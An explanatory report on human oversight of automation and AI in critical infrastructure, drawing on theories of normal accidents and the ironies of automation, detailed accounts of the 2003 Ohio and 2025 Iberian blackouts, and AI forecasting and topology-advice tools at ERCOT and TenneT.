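# AI automation in power grids, healthcare and other critical systems: complexity, opacity and human oversight

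## How automation can make a system harder to oversee

A critical system is one whose failure quickly endangers life, health or essential services. Power grids, hospitals, water supplies and air traffic control are all critical systems, and they have relied for decades on automatic equipment such as relays that disconnect a faulty line, pumps that deliver a drug at a set rate, and autopilots. More recently, their operators have added artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that learns patterns from past data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Some of it makes forecasts, such as predicting tomorrow's demand for electricity. Some provides decision support, which recommends an action and leaves a person to take it, and a smaller part acts by itself.

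People remain responsible for these systems, in some places by law. Whether they can meet that responsibility depends on the system's overseeability, meaning how well they can notice that it is failing, find out why, and intervene in time. Automation can raise or lower overseeability. Psychologists, sociologists and engineers described much of what lowers it long before control rooms used learned models, so this section starts with their work.

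### Four steps of oversight

To oversee a system, someone has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, decide what to do, and intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same steps (monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene) as a loop, because each intervention changes what there is to monitor.

In a hypothetical small-town waterworks, a controller reads a chlorine sensor in the outgoing water and sets the speed of a dosing pump. One operator watches the system at night. Dirt builds up on the sensor and makes it read too high, so the controller cuts the dose and the town's water slowly loses its disinfectant.

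The operator may never notice the problem, because her screen shows the reading from the same dirty sensor, and that reading looks perfect. She knows how to deal with a dirty sensor, and the manual switch works, but she has no sign that she needs to use it.

Suppose instead that a hand-held test at midnight shows hardly any chlorine. She can't tell whether the sensor, the pump or the software is at fault, because the controller keeps no record of why it slowed the pump, and she spends two hours replacing a pump that was fine. Or she finds the dirt within minutes but has to wait for a decision, because only the day manager may take the controller out of automatic mode. Or she has that authority and switches to manual, but the software returns to automatic a minute later.

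In each version, three of the steps would have gone well, and the town would still drink the water. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, suggest a rough measure that follows the same logic, for use when nothing better exists. It multiplies the share of failures that a check covers by the share of those that it detects and the share of those detected that somebody then corrects. With made-up rates of 90, 50 and 80 per cent, each of which might sound tolerable alone, the check deals with 36 per cent of failures.

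### Opacity, complexity and tight coupling

Opacity is people's inability to see how a system reached an output. It can come from the mathematics of the model. A neural network computes its output from thousands or billions of learned numbers, and an engineer can inspect every one of them without finding an understandable reason for the output. Opacity can also come from trade secrecy, when a vendor won't share what it knows about the system with the hospital or grid operator using it. Missing records are a third source. If nobody stored the inputs, software version or output, even a ten-line program controlling a waterworks can be opaque, with no trade secrets involved.

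*How the machine thinks*, an article on algorithms for tasks such as credit scoring and spam filtering, also distinguishes secrecy from the opacity of machine learning itself. It adds technical illiteracy, where an explanation may exist but the reader may lack the training to follow it. These problems need largely different remedies. Better explanation methods cannot remove secrecy terms from a vendor's contract, and neither they nor a new contract can recover logs that nobody kept. Missing records are usually the cheapest of these problems to fix.

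A system is complex, as distinct from opaque, when its many parts interact in ways that are hard to predict from the parts alone. It is tightly coupled when its parts are linked so directly that a fault spreads before people can respond. A power grid can surprise its engineers in the seconds after a line fails, even if every relay is fully documented. An opaque X-ray model can still be loosely coupled to the patient if a radiologist has a day to reread the image before anyone acts on it.

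Real-time oversight works only if people can notice, diagnose, decide and intervene before a fault causes harm. Opacity and complexity mostly slow the diagnosis, and tight coupling leaves less time to respond. Manheim and Homewood list the mismatch between human and machine speeds among the main ways supervision fails. Some equipment always runs too fast for people to supervise in real time. No driver could supervise a car's fuel injection pulse by pulse, for example, so engineers set its limits in advance.

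### Normal accidents and high reliability

The best-known theory of complexity and coupling grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, the sociologist Perrow (1999) argued that a major accident is close to inevitable in some kinds of system. His reasoning, which he later condensed in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, is that every part fails now and then, so designers add backups and alarms to handle the failures they foresee. In a complex system, though, two or more small failures can interact in a way that nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, though he expected them to be rare.

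The Three Mile Island accident is the classic example. Four things failed. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone, but together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators noticed within moments that something was wrong but couldn't diagnose it, and following their training made matters worse. Over half the core melted, and all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

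Two consequences of Perrow's theory matter for automation. Extra safeguards are also extra parts, so they can create new kinds of accident. And a system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs fast central decisions, but also needs discretion for people on the spot, who can see the odd details. Perrow saw no clear way to have both without massive and inefficient redesign, and thought that some systems with catastrophic potential should be abandoned. The theory explains fewer accidents than its fame suggests. By Perrow's own account, it does not cover Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle or the *Exxon Valdez*, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them.

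Researchers at Berkeley asked why some organisations that do dangerous work rarely fail. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes three they were studying: grid control at the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on a carrier's deck must halt flights if they see danger, without asking a superior, and faces no penalty for being wrong. Almost the whole crew changes about every forty months, so the ship trains people constantly. This account suggests that practice and local authority can make up for a good deal of complexity.

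It is doubtful that this fully answers Perrow. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the same line of research, notes that the original studies covered subunits that may not represent their organisations. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both Perrow and the research on reliable organisations. Perrow graded whole industries even though designs within an industry differ, and conceded that the grades might partly reflect accident records that were already known. Perrow's chart places aircraft among the high-risk systems, yet airlines have very few accidents. The reliable organisations that were studied were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers split the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Dulac,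 Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that aircraft carriers can delay or divert planes in peacetime, and that their landing accident rate is relatively high.

Both sides of the debate support the conclusion that complexity and coupling make a system dangerous, and that designers choose much of both. Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, although simpler and more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals with some loss of efficiency. People who connect an AI model to a power grid or hospital ward face the same choice. They can send its output straight to a switch or hold it for a person to review first.

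### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a job can increase the human operator's difficulties instead of removing them.

The argument begins with the designer, who regards people as unreliable and automates whatever can be specified. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, in no particular order and with little thought given to how anyone would do them. These tasks are, broadly, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

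Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. After years of only monitoring, an experienced operator performs like an inexperienced one. Operators also lose knowledge of the process, because people remember what they use and learn a process properly only by acting on it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience. The cases that reach the operator have also become harder. Something has already gone wrong, so they require more than average skill when the operator has less. Researchers have since begun to measure whether clinicians who work with AI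 lose skill in the same way.

The operator also lacks context. In manually run plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over from an automatic controller within a minute has had no such preparation and acts on very little information.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge calls monitoring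 it "an impossible task", because the operator has no good standard for judging those decisions.

Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it. Suppose the waterworks' chlorine solution slowly loses strength. The controller runs the pump a little faster each day and the water stays within limits, until the pump reaches full speed and the chlorine level drops. An operator setting the pump by hand would have noticed the change weeks earlier.

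Bainbridge recommends giving operators a period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, and where a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if these are less efficient. Failures that unfold within seconds need an automatic response, and if no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The best automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. But Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the idea of irony to training, procedures and design, which can also enlarge the problem they were meant to solve.

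The paper bases its argument on the small studies of its day, and several of its steps are plausible inferences more than measured effects. The argument applies easily to AI because it does not depend on how the automation works internally.

### What an overseer needs

Automated systems are often described as having a human in the loop, who must approve each action before it takes effect, or a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can intervene. At the waterworks, an operator in the loop would confirm every change in pump speed, while an operator on the loop would only be able to stop the controller. Neither arrangement guarantees effective oversight. Manheim and Homewood warn that an approval step can make a process look supervised when it is effectively automatic and the person's approval is a formality. Having a human on the loop depends on sustained attention, which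 Bainbridge thought people could not maintain.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets a more demanding test, under which an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option" and does not count. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, the risk and the available actions. The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. A manager with a production target may not want to, nor may a clerk who has to file a report after every override.

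The waterworks operator whose screen shows readings from a dirty sensor lacks epistemic access, and the one whose switch resets itself lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues offer a definition rather than an experimental result, and they leave open how much of each condition a given job requires. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can't guarantee an overseer's good intentions but can encourage them by making the work motivating.

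The definition also bears on blame, because Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. An overseer who lacks any of them is therefore not responsible for the outcome, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. People seem to sense something like this. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Organisations can still ignore this, and Gaube and colleagues describe overseers who are left responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so.

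Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight, which the term "human oversight" tends to combine. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failure, for example through a hard limit on an infusion pump's dose or a requirement that a person approve each step. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of management and policy, and it detects failures, repairs them, or gives people reasons to avoid repeating them. The two overlap in what they call active oversight, where someone watches a system live and intervenes, because the intervention is an act of control. Late detection is good enough when the harm can be undone, as when a bank finds a fraudulent payment the next morning, which it can often reverse. When harm is quick and permanent, as with a fatal drug dose, only control can prevent it, though a review board and an audit trail may prevent a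 later death. Both control and oversight depend on someone being able to detect the failure.

### The case for automation

These arguments count against automation only if the people it replaces were easy to oversee, and often they were not. Rochlin and colleagues found that probably no single person in the Navy knew all the tasks of carrier flight operations. Little of the process was written down, and the only reliable way to learn it was on a working ship. An experienced operator's sense that something is wrong also leaves no record. Bainbridge acknowledged that people running a plant by hand notice problems in the variables they are using but can be as bad as anyone at noticing problems in other variables.

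Instruments and software can show people things they couldn't see before. Manheim and Homewood give the example of the speedometer, which measures a car's speed better than the driver can sense it. With a model, an organisation can store every input and output, compare them with what happened later, and often run the same case again, which it can't do with decisions made by staff. Automation can also free people to concentrate on harder tasks. In one study that Bainbridge reports, pilots planned further ahead in aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying. In another, an autopilot improved performance in a busy cockpit simulator, though people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control.

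Human intervention also carries risk. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence on oversight mixed, because people have caught automated errors but have also overridden correct outputs. They describe an arrangement in which the software proposes a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The software proceeds alone if the set holds a single answer, and a person picks if it holds several. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate.

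None of this happens unless somebody designs for it. A log helps only if it records the right data and the auditor can recognise a failure. At the waterworks, staff could have detected the dirty sensor from the controller's own data only if they had stored a record of pump speed against water flow and compared it each week with a manual chlorine test.

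## Two blackouts in which operators could not see the failure

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. On 28 April 2025, another cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal, home to nearly 60 million. AI caused neither blackout. They involved alarm software, relays with fixed thresholds, hand-operated switches and the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid. Control rooms are now adding AI tools that forecast and advise. The two blackouts are a useful baseline for judging these tools because conventional automation had already hidden a great deal from operators.

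### Frequency, voltage and cascades

Grids store little electricity, so generators have to produce it at the moment customers use it. A grid's frequency is the rate at which its current alternates, 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. It rises when generators produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. All the generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency is nearly the same everywhere. If it falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers to protect the rest of the grid. Engineers call this load shedding.

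Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, differs from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment in every cycle without doing any lasting work. Motors and heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, lightly loaded lines supply it, and generators can do either. If a region has too little, the voltage sags and the grid may collapse. Too much raises the voltage until it could damage equipment, which protective relays then disconnect.

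When a line disconnects, or "trips", the power it carried immediately shifts to other lines. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that losing any single line or generator would not overload another, a rule known as N-1. When the grid doesn't meet this rule, one trip can cause another. A chain of such trips spreading over a widening area is called a cascade.

Nobody can measure everything on a large grid, so operators rely on software called a state estimator. It uses the available measurements and a model of which lines are in service to calculate the voltages and flows across the whole network. A second program, contingency analysis, then simulates the loss of one line or generator after another to check whether the grid would survive it. Both programs depend on observability, which is how much of a system's actual state people can work out from its measurements.

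### Ohio, 2003: the alarms stop

The fullest account of the first blackout is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which draws on computer logs, interviews and recorded phone calls. The trouble began at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, on an ordinary warm afternoon. At 13:31 one of its power plants near Cleveland, rated at 597 megawatts (MW), shut down. The grid stayed within its limits but was less able to withstand further losses.

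Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm. The program kept running but produced no further output, and new data piled up until it overflowed the program's memory buffers. The control system had no alarm to warn operators of this failure. Most of the rest of the system still worked, collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring control rooms. The operators did not know that the alarms had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. Had they known, they could have searched the screens by hand, though slowly.

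Switching to a backup server made things worse. At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm software failed, and a second server automatically took over its programs, including the stalled alarm software. Thirteen minutes later the second server failed too. Operators' screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds, but some now took as long as 59 seconds. In one room, paper charts of the utility's load and of the flow on key lines kept scrolling, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. The task force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported this, although someone on a recorded call at 15:01 mentioned "flatlining".

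The failing servers had automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff. By 15:08 the staff had restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was still frozen. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving, and nobody there told them of the problem until 15:42.

While the alarms were silent, FirstEnergy lost three of its 345-kilovolt (kV) lines, at 15:05:41, 15:32:03 and 15:41:35. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was carrying only 44 per cent of it. Each had touched an overgrown tree beneath it, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

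People outside FirstEnergy could see parts of the failure. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP phoned about a shared line that had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and let the matter drop. AEP called again at 15:19 to say that its own relay had confirmed the event, and the operator repeated that he had no alarms and saw no problem. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant phoned three times about swinging voltages, the last time to warn that the unit was close to tripping. Psychologists would recognise this reliance on alarms as automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, though here the "output" was an absence of alarms. At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator finally told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

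The control room's setup made the clues hard to combine. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the one responsible for transmission, each desk kept its own handwritten log, and there was no wall map of the network. No one had trained for emergencies on a simulator. FirstEnergy's alarms had also failed before, and a staff member told investigators that such failures were not unusual. Bainbridge had asked twenty years earlier who would notice a broken alarm, and FirstEnergy had left that job to people who had no particular reason to check.

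### The regional coordinator's missing analysis

MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability across much of the Midwest, was also supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's grid. It ran a state estimator and contingency analysis for the wider region, but it considered both tools still under development that August, and for nearly four hours neither was of much use.

At about 12:15 the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements, because its model still showed a line as in service when it was out. To find the fault, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the model and had a good result by 13:00, but forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch.

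MISO discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. A line in southern Ohio, in another coordinator's area, had tripped at 14:02, and MISO's model did not receive its status automatically. An engineer suspected that line and asked about it at 15:09, but a MISO operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent another twenty minutes trying to make the calculation work on that assumption. MISO completed a contingency analysis at 15:41, when FirstEnergy was already losing its third line. Full automatic operation returned at 16:04.

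The southern Ohio line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy and contributed to the blackout only by making MISO's model wrong. MISO received signals that switches on FirstEnergy's lines had opened, but an operator had to look up which line a switch belonged to. MISO learned of the 15:05 trip only when it reviewed its logs that evening.

Two organisations lost their main warning tools on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons, which resembles the coincidences in Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The task force was less fatalistic and told both governments that the blackout could have been prevented. It blamed the operators' lack of awareness and MISO's weak diagnostic support, along with two causes unrelated to software: inadequate tree trimming and FirstEnergy's failure to understand its own system.

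### From one line to 61,800 megawatts

After the third 345-kV line failed, power shifted onto the smaller 138-kV lines around Akron and Cleveland, which sagged and tripped in turn. At 16:05:57 Sammis-Star, the last large line into the area from the south-east, also tripped, although it had not touched a tree. Its relay divided the line's voltage by its current to get an apparent impedance, *Z* = *V*/*I*. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a very low *Z* normally means a fault. A severe overload with sagging voltage also produces a very low *Z*, and the relay, though working as designed, could not distinguish the overload from a short circuit.

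By then, an hour and sixteen seconds had passed since FirstEnergy lost the first of its 345-kV lines. The rest of the collapse took about seven minutes. Similar relays tripped line after line through Ohio and Michigan, power surged around Lake Erie, and the north-east separated from the rest of the eastern grid and broke into islands. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had shut down and the blackout had affected 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States were without power for four days. The task force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started.

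According to the report's modelling, disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped would have averted the wider blackout. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load and under 3 per cent of the load eventually lost. Elsewhere the report is more cautious and says that by 15:46 even a large cut may have come too late.

A working alarm might not have saved the grid, because FirstEnergy lacked other safeguards too. It had no automatic load shedding and few switches for cutting off customers remotely. It also did not routinely run contingency analyses, so an operator who knew about the first trip might still not have known that the grid could no longer survive another. Alarms would have given the operators most of an hour to work this out, but it is uncertain how well they would have used that time.

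### Spain and Portugal, 2025: too much voltage

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the Iberian blackout. Experts from operators in unaffected countries led the panel, though Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, also had a member on it. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe in over twenty years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

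Spain's voltage began to vary noticeably from about 10:30 that morning. Oscillations followed, in which power and voltage swing rhythmically between parts of a grid. The first began about half an hour before the blackout and lasted four minutes, S&P Global reported. It was local to the peninsula, but a later one involved a wider area of Europe. Control-room operators in Spain and France noticed both and followed an agreed procedure, switching on extra lines, reducing the flow between the two countries and setting the direct-current link between them to a fixed power.

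These measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. Spreading the same power over more lines, or exporting less of it, reduces the load on each line, and lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, which raises the voltage. When voltage was low during the swings, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage. Spanish operators switched these by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

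Power plants should have absorbed the surplus, but most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning they kept a constant ratio between the power they sent out and the reactive power they absorbed. A plant that produces 100 MW and absorbs 10 units of reactive power, for example, will absorb only 5 if it cuts its output to 50 MW, regardless of the voltage. A sudden cut in output therefore pushes the voltage up. Conventional plants had to follow a reactive-power target at least 75 per cent of the time, but some fell short. The rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond and set no financial consequence for missing the target.

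*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects two explanations that many commentators gave: renewable energy itself and a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. It quotes the panel's finding that the grid would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia, and notes that wind and solar plants could have controlled voltage if Spain had required them to. Red Eléctrica had asked for that change and was waiting for the regulator's approval. The paper's argument seems right as far as it goes, although ruling out renewables as the cause is easy to confuse with ruling out the way Spain ran them.

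### Thirty-two seconds

The first large trip occurred just before 12:33. The panel's slides cover the sequence up to the loss of the links with neighbouring countries, and the trade publication Digital Substation reports the time of the full blackout.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada trips, removing 355 MW of wind and solar generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip (727 MW) |
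| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to trip (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula drops out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout |

Each plant that tripped had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage at nearby plants and brought their relays closer to tripping. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a paper on detecting such cascades, points out that standard real-time contingency analysis checks flows and voltages on the transmission network after a simulated loss, whereas the danger in Spain was at the relays of neighbouring plants.

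The automatic defences did not change the outcome. When the loss of generation made frequency fall, relays in both countries disconnected pumps and blocks of customers, as they should when demand exceeds supply. But cutting demand also tends to raise voltage, because it lightens the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. High voltage had already been disconnecting the generators. Portugal lost no generation until 12:33:18, and eleven seconds later it had blacked out too. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW. Full restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

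### What the control rooms could not know

At the first trip in Granada, the transmission side of the transformer was at 417.9 kV when its overvoltage protection acted, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of the panel's slides for an engineers' workshop. The Spanish limit was 435 kV, so a controller looking at that number would have had no reason to worry. The last readings before the Badajoz trips, between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, were high but also within the limit.

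Part of the explanation is that the voltage inside a plant's own network can differ from the voltage where the plant connects to the grid. The panel found that some plants controlled their internal voltage in ways that did not suit the wider system. Many plants also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not match what the grid needed. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips did not comply with the requirements. The government's inquiry had reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Strategic Energy quotes the minister Sara Aagesen as saying that some generators disconnected before the voltage had passed the regulatory thresholds. An overvoltage relay is a very simple form of automation, but these relays were opaque to the control room because operators could not rely on the official thresholds to predict when a relay would act.

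Small generators left a larger gap in what operators could see. Household solar panels and other units under 1 MW also disconnected as the voltage rose, and the companies running the local distribution grids had no live data on their output. When these units disconnected, the homes and businesses they had been supplying drew more power from the transmission grid, where this appeared as a rise in demand. The panel could only estimate how much small generation Spain lost, and part of its evidence came from a single manufacturer of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid.

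Investigators also lacked the measurements to reconstruct the oscillations fully. One oscillation had a frequency of 0.63 hertz, or one swing about every 1.6 seconds. Ordinary grid telemetry typically takes a reading every few seconds, so it would miss most of that movement. Spain had too few phasor measurement units (PMUs), which record many precisely timed readings a second and are needed to capture such oscillations. The panel also had trouble getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generation companies, and some data was still missing when it published its factual account in October 2025. That account drew on more than 300 gigabytes of data and the work of over 75 experts, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

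Assigning blame has taken longer still, because the panel's remit excluded liability. In October, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the Spanish regulator expected to close about fifty cases by March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last. By December the regulator had calculated its first fines, for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Only Iberdrola, ANAT and Redeia, which owns Red Eléctrica, faced cases in the most serious category.

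Several of the panel's 21 recommendations concern observability. The panel says operators should monitor reactive-power reserves in real time, with alerts before voltage reaches a critical level. They should also install more PMUs and detect oscillations automatically, and transmission and distribution companies should share data in a standard format after an incident. Others concern the devices themselves. The panel wants generators to control voltage actively, plant owners to check their protection settings, small units to ride through brief voltage rises, and load-shedding plans to account for fast changes in voltage.

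The second group probably matters more. Better screens would have helped in the morning, when operators still had time to connect reactors or call on another power plant. After 12:32:57 no display could have helped, because nobody can diagnose a new kind of collapse and act on it in 32 seconds.

### A slow failure and a fast one

FirstEnergy's operators failed at the first of the four steps of oversight. The correct data was in their own computers and in their neighbours' control rooms, but for almost an hour and a half they did not notice that the alarm software meant to draw their attention to it had stopped working. A simple remedy is for a monitoring program to send a regular signal that it is working, and for a separate device to sound an alarm when the signal stops. If alarm software can keep running but produce nothing, the signal has to come from a test alarm that passes through the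 whole chain, because a check that the process was running misled FirstEnergy's computer staff.

The Spanish operators noticed trouble and acted on it, but they did not know how thousands of devices owned by others would respond to a rising voltage. Once those devices began to act, the tight coupling between them left no time to find out. A signal from each program showing that it was running would have changed nothing, because the relays were working. In this case, the useful work has to happen months earlier, when someone sets a threshold, checks it and records it where the grid operator can find it.

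More automation would have helped in 2025. Operators had to switch the reactors manually, while relays disconnected the generators automatically, so the actions that lowered the voltage were slower than those that raised it. Wind and solar plants could have responded in time if they had adjusted their reactive power automatically. Ohio also lacked the kind of automatic load shedding that might have contained the failure around Cleveland.

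Some of the advice was the same after both blackouts. In 2004 the task force recommended better real-time tools for operators and time-synchronised recorders across the North American grid. Twenty-two years later, the European panel recommended more of both.

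## AI advice in grid control rooms

Some of the tools that grid operators have added to their control rooms since 2003 use AI, mostly to forecast and in a few places to suggest actions. In the accounts operators have published, a person still decides whether to act on the output. Other programs switch lines by themselves, but those with published results run on simulated grids, where researchers have trained and ranked them since 2019.

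### Forecasts, warnings and text

ERCOT runs the grid that serves about 90 per cent of Texas's electricity demand. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) separates tools in use from tools under consideration. In August 2025 ERCOT was using two machine-learning tools for forecasting. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts demand from large customers that can change their consumption at short notice. Every hour, both tools forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the results of seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

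A forecast can mislead operators even though it doesn't switch any equipment itself. If the battery forecast is too high, they may count on evening power that isn't there. Forecasting is still one of the easier uses of AI to oversee, because the true value arrives within hours and anyone can compare it with the forecast. This check is least reliable for hours when the grid is under stress, because there are few of them to compare.

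ERCOT also lists among its current uses a tool that looks for odd prices in the real-time market, though the text says engineers are still developing it. Most pricing errors came from wrong data entering the program that dispatches generators. The existing check follows fixed rules, and some errors could go undetected for more than six months. A learned model might make the system easier to oversee by helping people notice errors, which is the first of the four steps of oversight.

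In the same document, ERCOT discusses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, only as a possibility. It suggests that staff could use them to search operating guidelines and maintenance schedules. The models could also interpret live measurements and recommend emergency actions such as load shedding (disconnecting customers), but ERCOT notes that they have little training in power engineering, are not adapted to physical principles and have limited reliability in critical applications. The emergency use is riskier because an operator would have little time to check a recommendation, whereas an employee can check an answer about a maintenance schedule against the manual.

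Adoption has been slow, partly because engineers hesitate to trust results they can't interpret. ERCOT also says that much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent and scattered, that few of its staff are ready to build such models, and that the industry's security standards restrict cloud computing. Models also need continual retuning because the grid keeps changing. PJM (2024), another American grid operator, similarly concluded from its own trials that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight".

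### Rerouting power inside a substation

AI that recommends switching actions comes closer to the operator's main job. It deals with congestion, which occurs when a line or transformer approaches or exceeds the load it can safely carry. Operators usually relieve congestion through redispatch, paying one generator to produce less and another to produce more. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, describe changing the grid's topology, or how its parts are connected, as a cheaper alternative that operators underuse.

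Operators can reroute power by disconnecting a line or by changing the connections inside a substation, where lines, generators and customers connect to metal conductors called busbars. When the busbars are joined, everything attached to them meets at a single electrical point. If the operator separates the busbars and divides the connections between them, the substation becomes two electrical points, and power takes different routes.

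In an invented example, two wind farms producing 220 and 180 MW feed a substation, and two lines, each able to carry 250 MW, run from it to a city. Power divides between parallel lines according to how strongly each one opposes the flow. If the second line opposes it three times as strongly as the first, then with the substation's busbars joined, the first line carries 300 MW, a fifth over its limit, and the second carries 100 MW. The operator then separates the busbars, so that the larger wind farm feeds only the first line and the smaller one only the second. The lines now carry 220 and 180 MW, both within their limits, and no generator has changed its output. However, each wind farm now depends on a single line.

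On a real grid, a change at one substation alters flows on distant lines, so nobody can work out its effect just by looking. There are also too many possible arrangements to try them all. A substation with ten connections and two busbars has 512, counting mirror images once and including unusable ones, and two such substations have more than 260,000 combinations. Van der Sar and colleagues note that operators often rely on experience because simulating the options takes too long.

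### What GridOptions does

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has given its operators a tool called GridOptions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room, while *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) calls it one of the first. TenneT employees contributed to both papers.

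The GridOptions tool proposes ways to prevent congestion forecast for up to 24 hours ahead. It uses quality-diversity optimisation, which finds many good strategies that differ from one another, where an ordinary optimiser looks for a single best one. For example, one strategy might remove nearly all the congestion with several switching actions, while another removes most of it with a single action. The tool scores each strategy on several objectives, and the operator decides how to trade them off.

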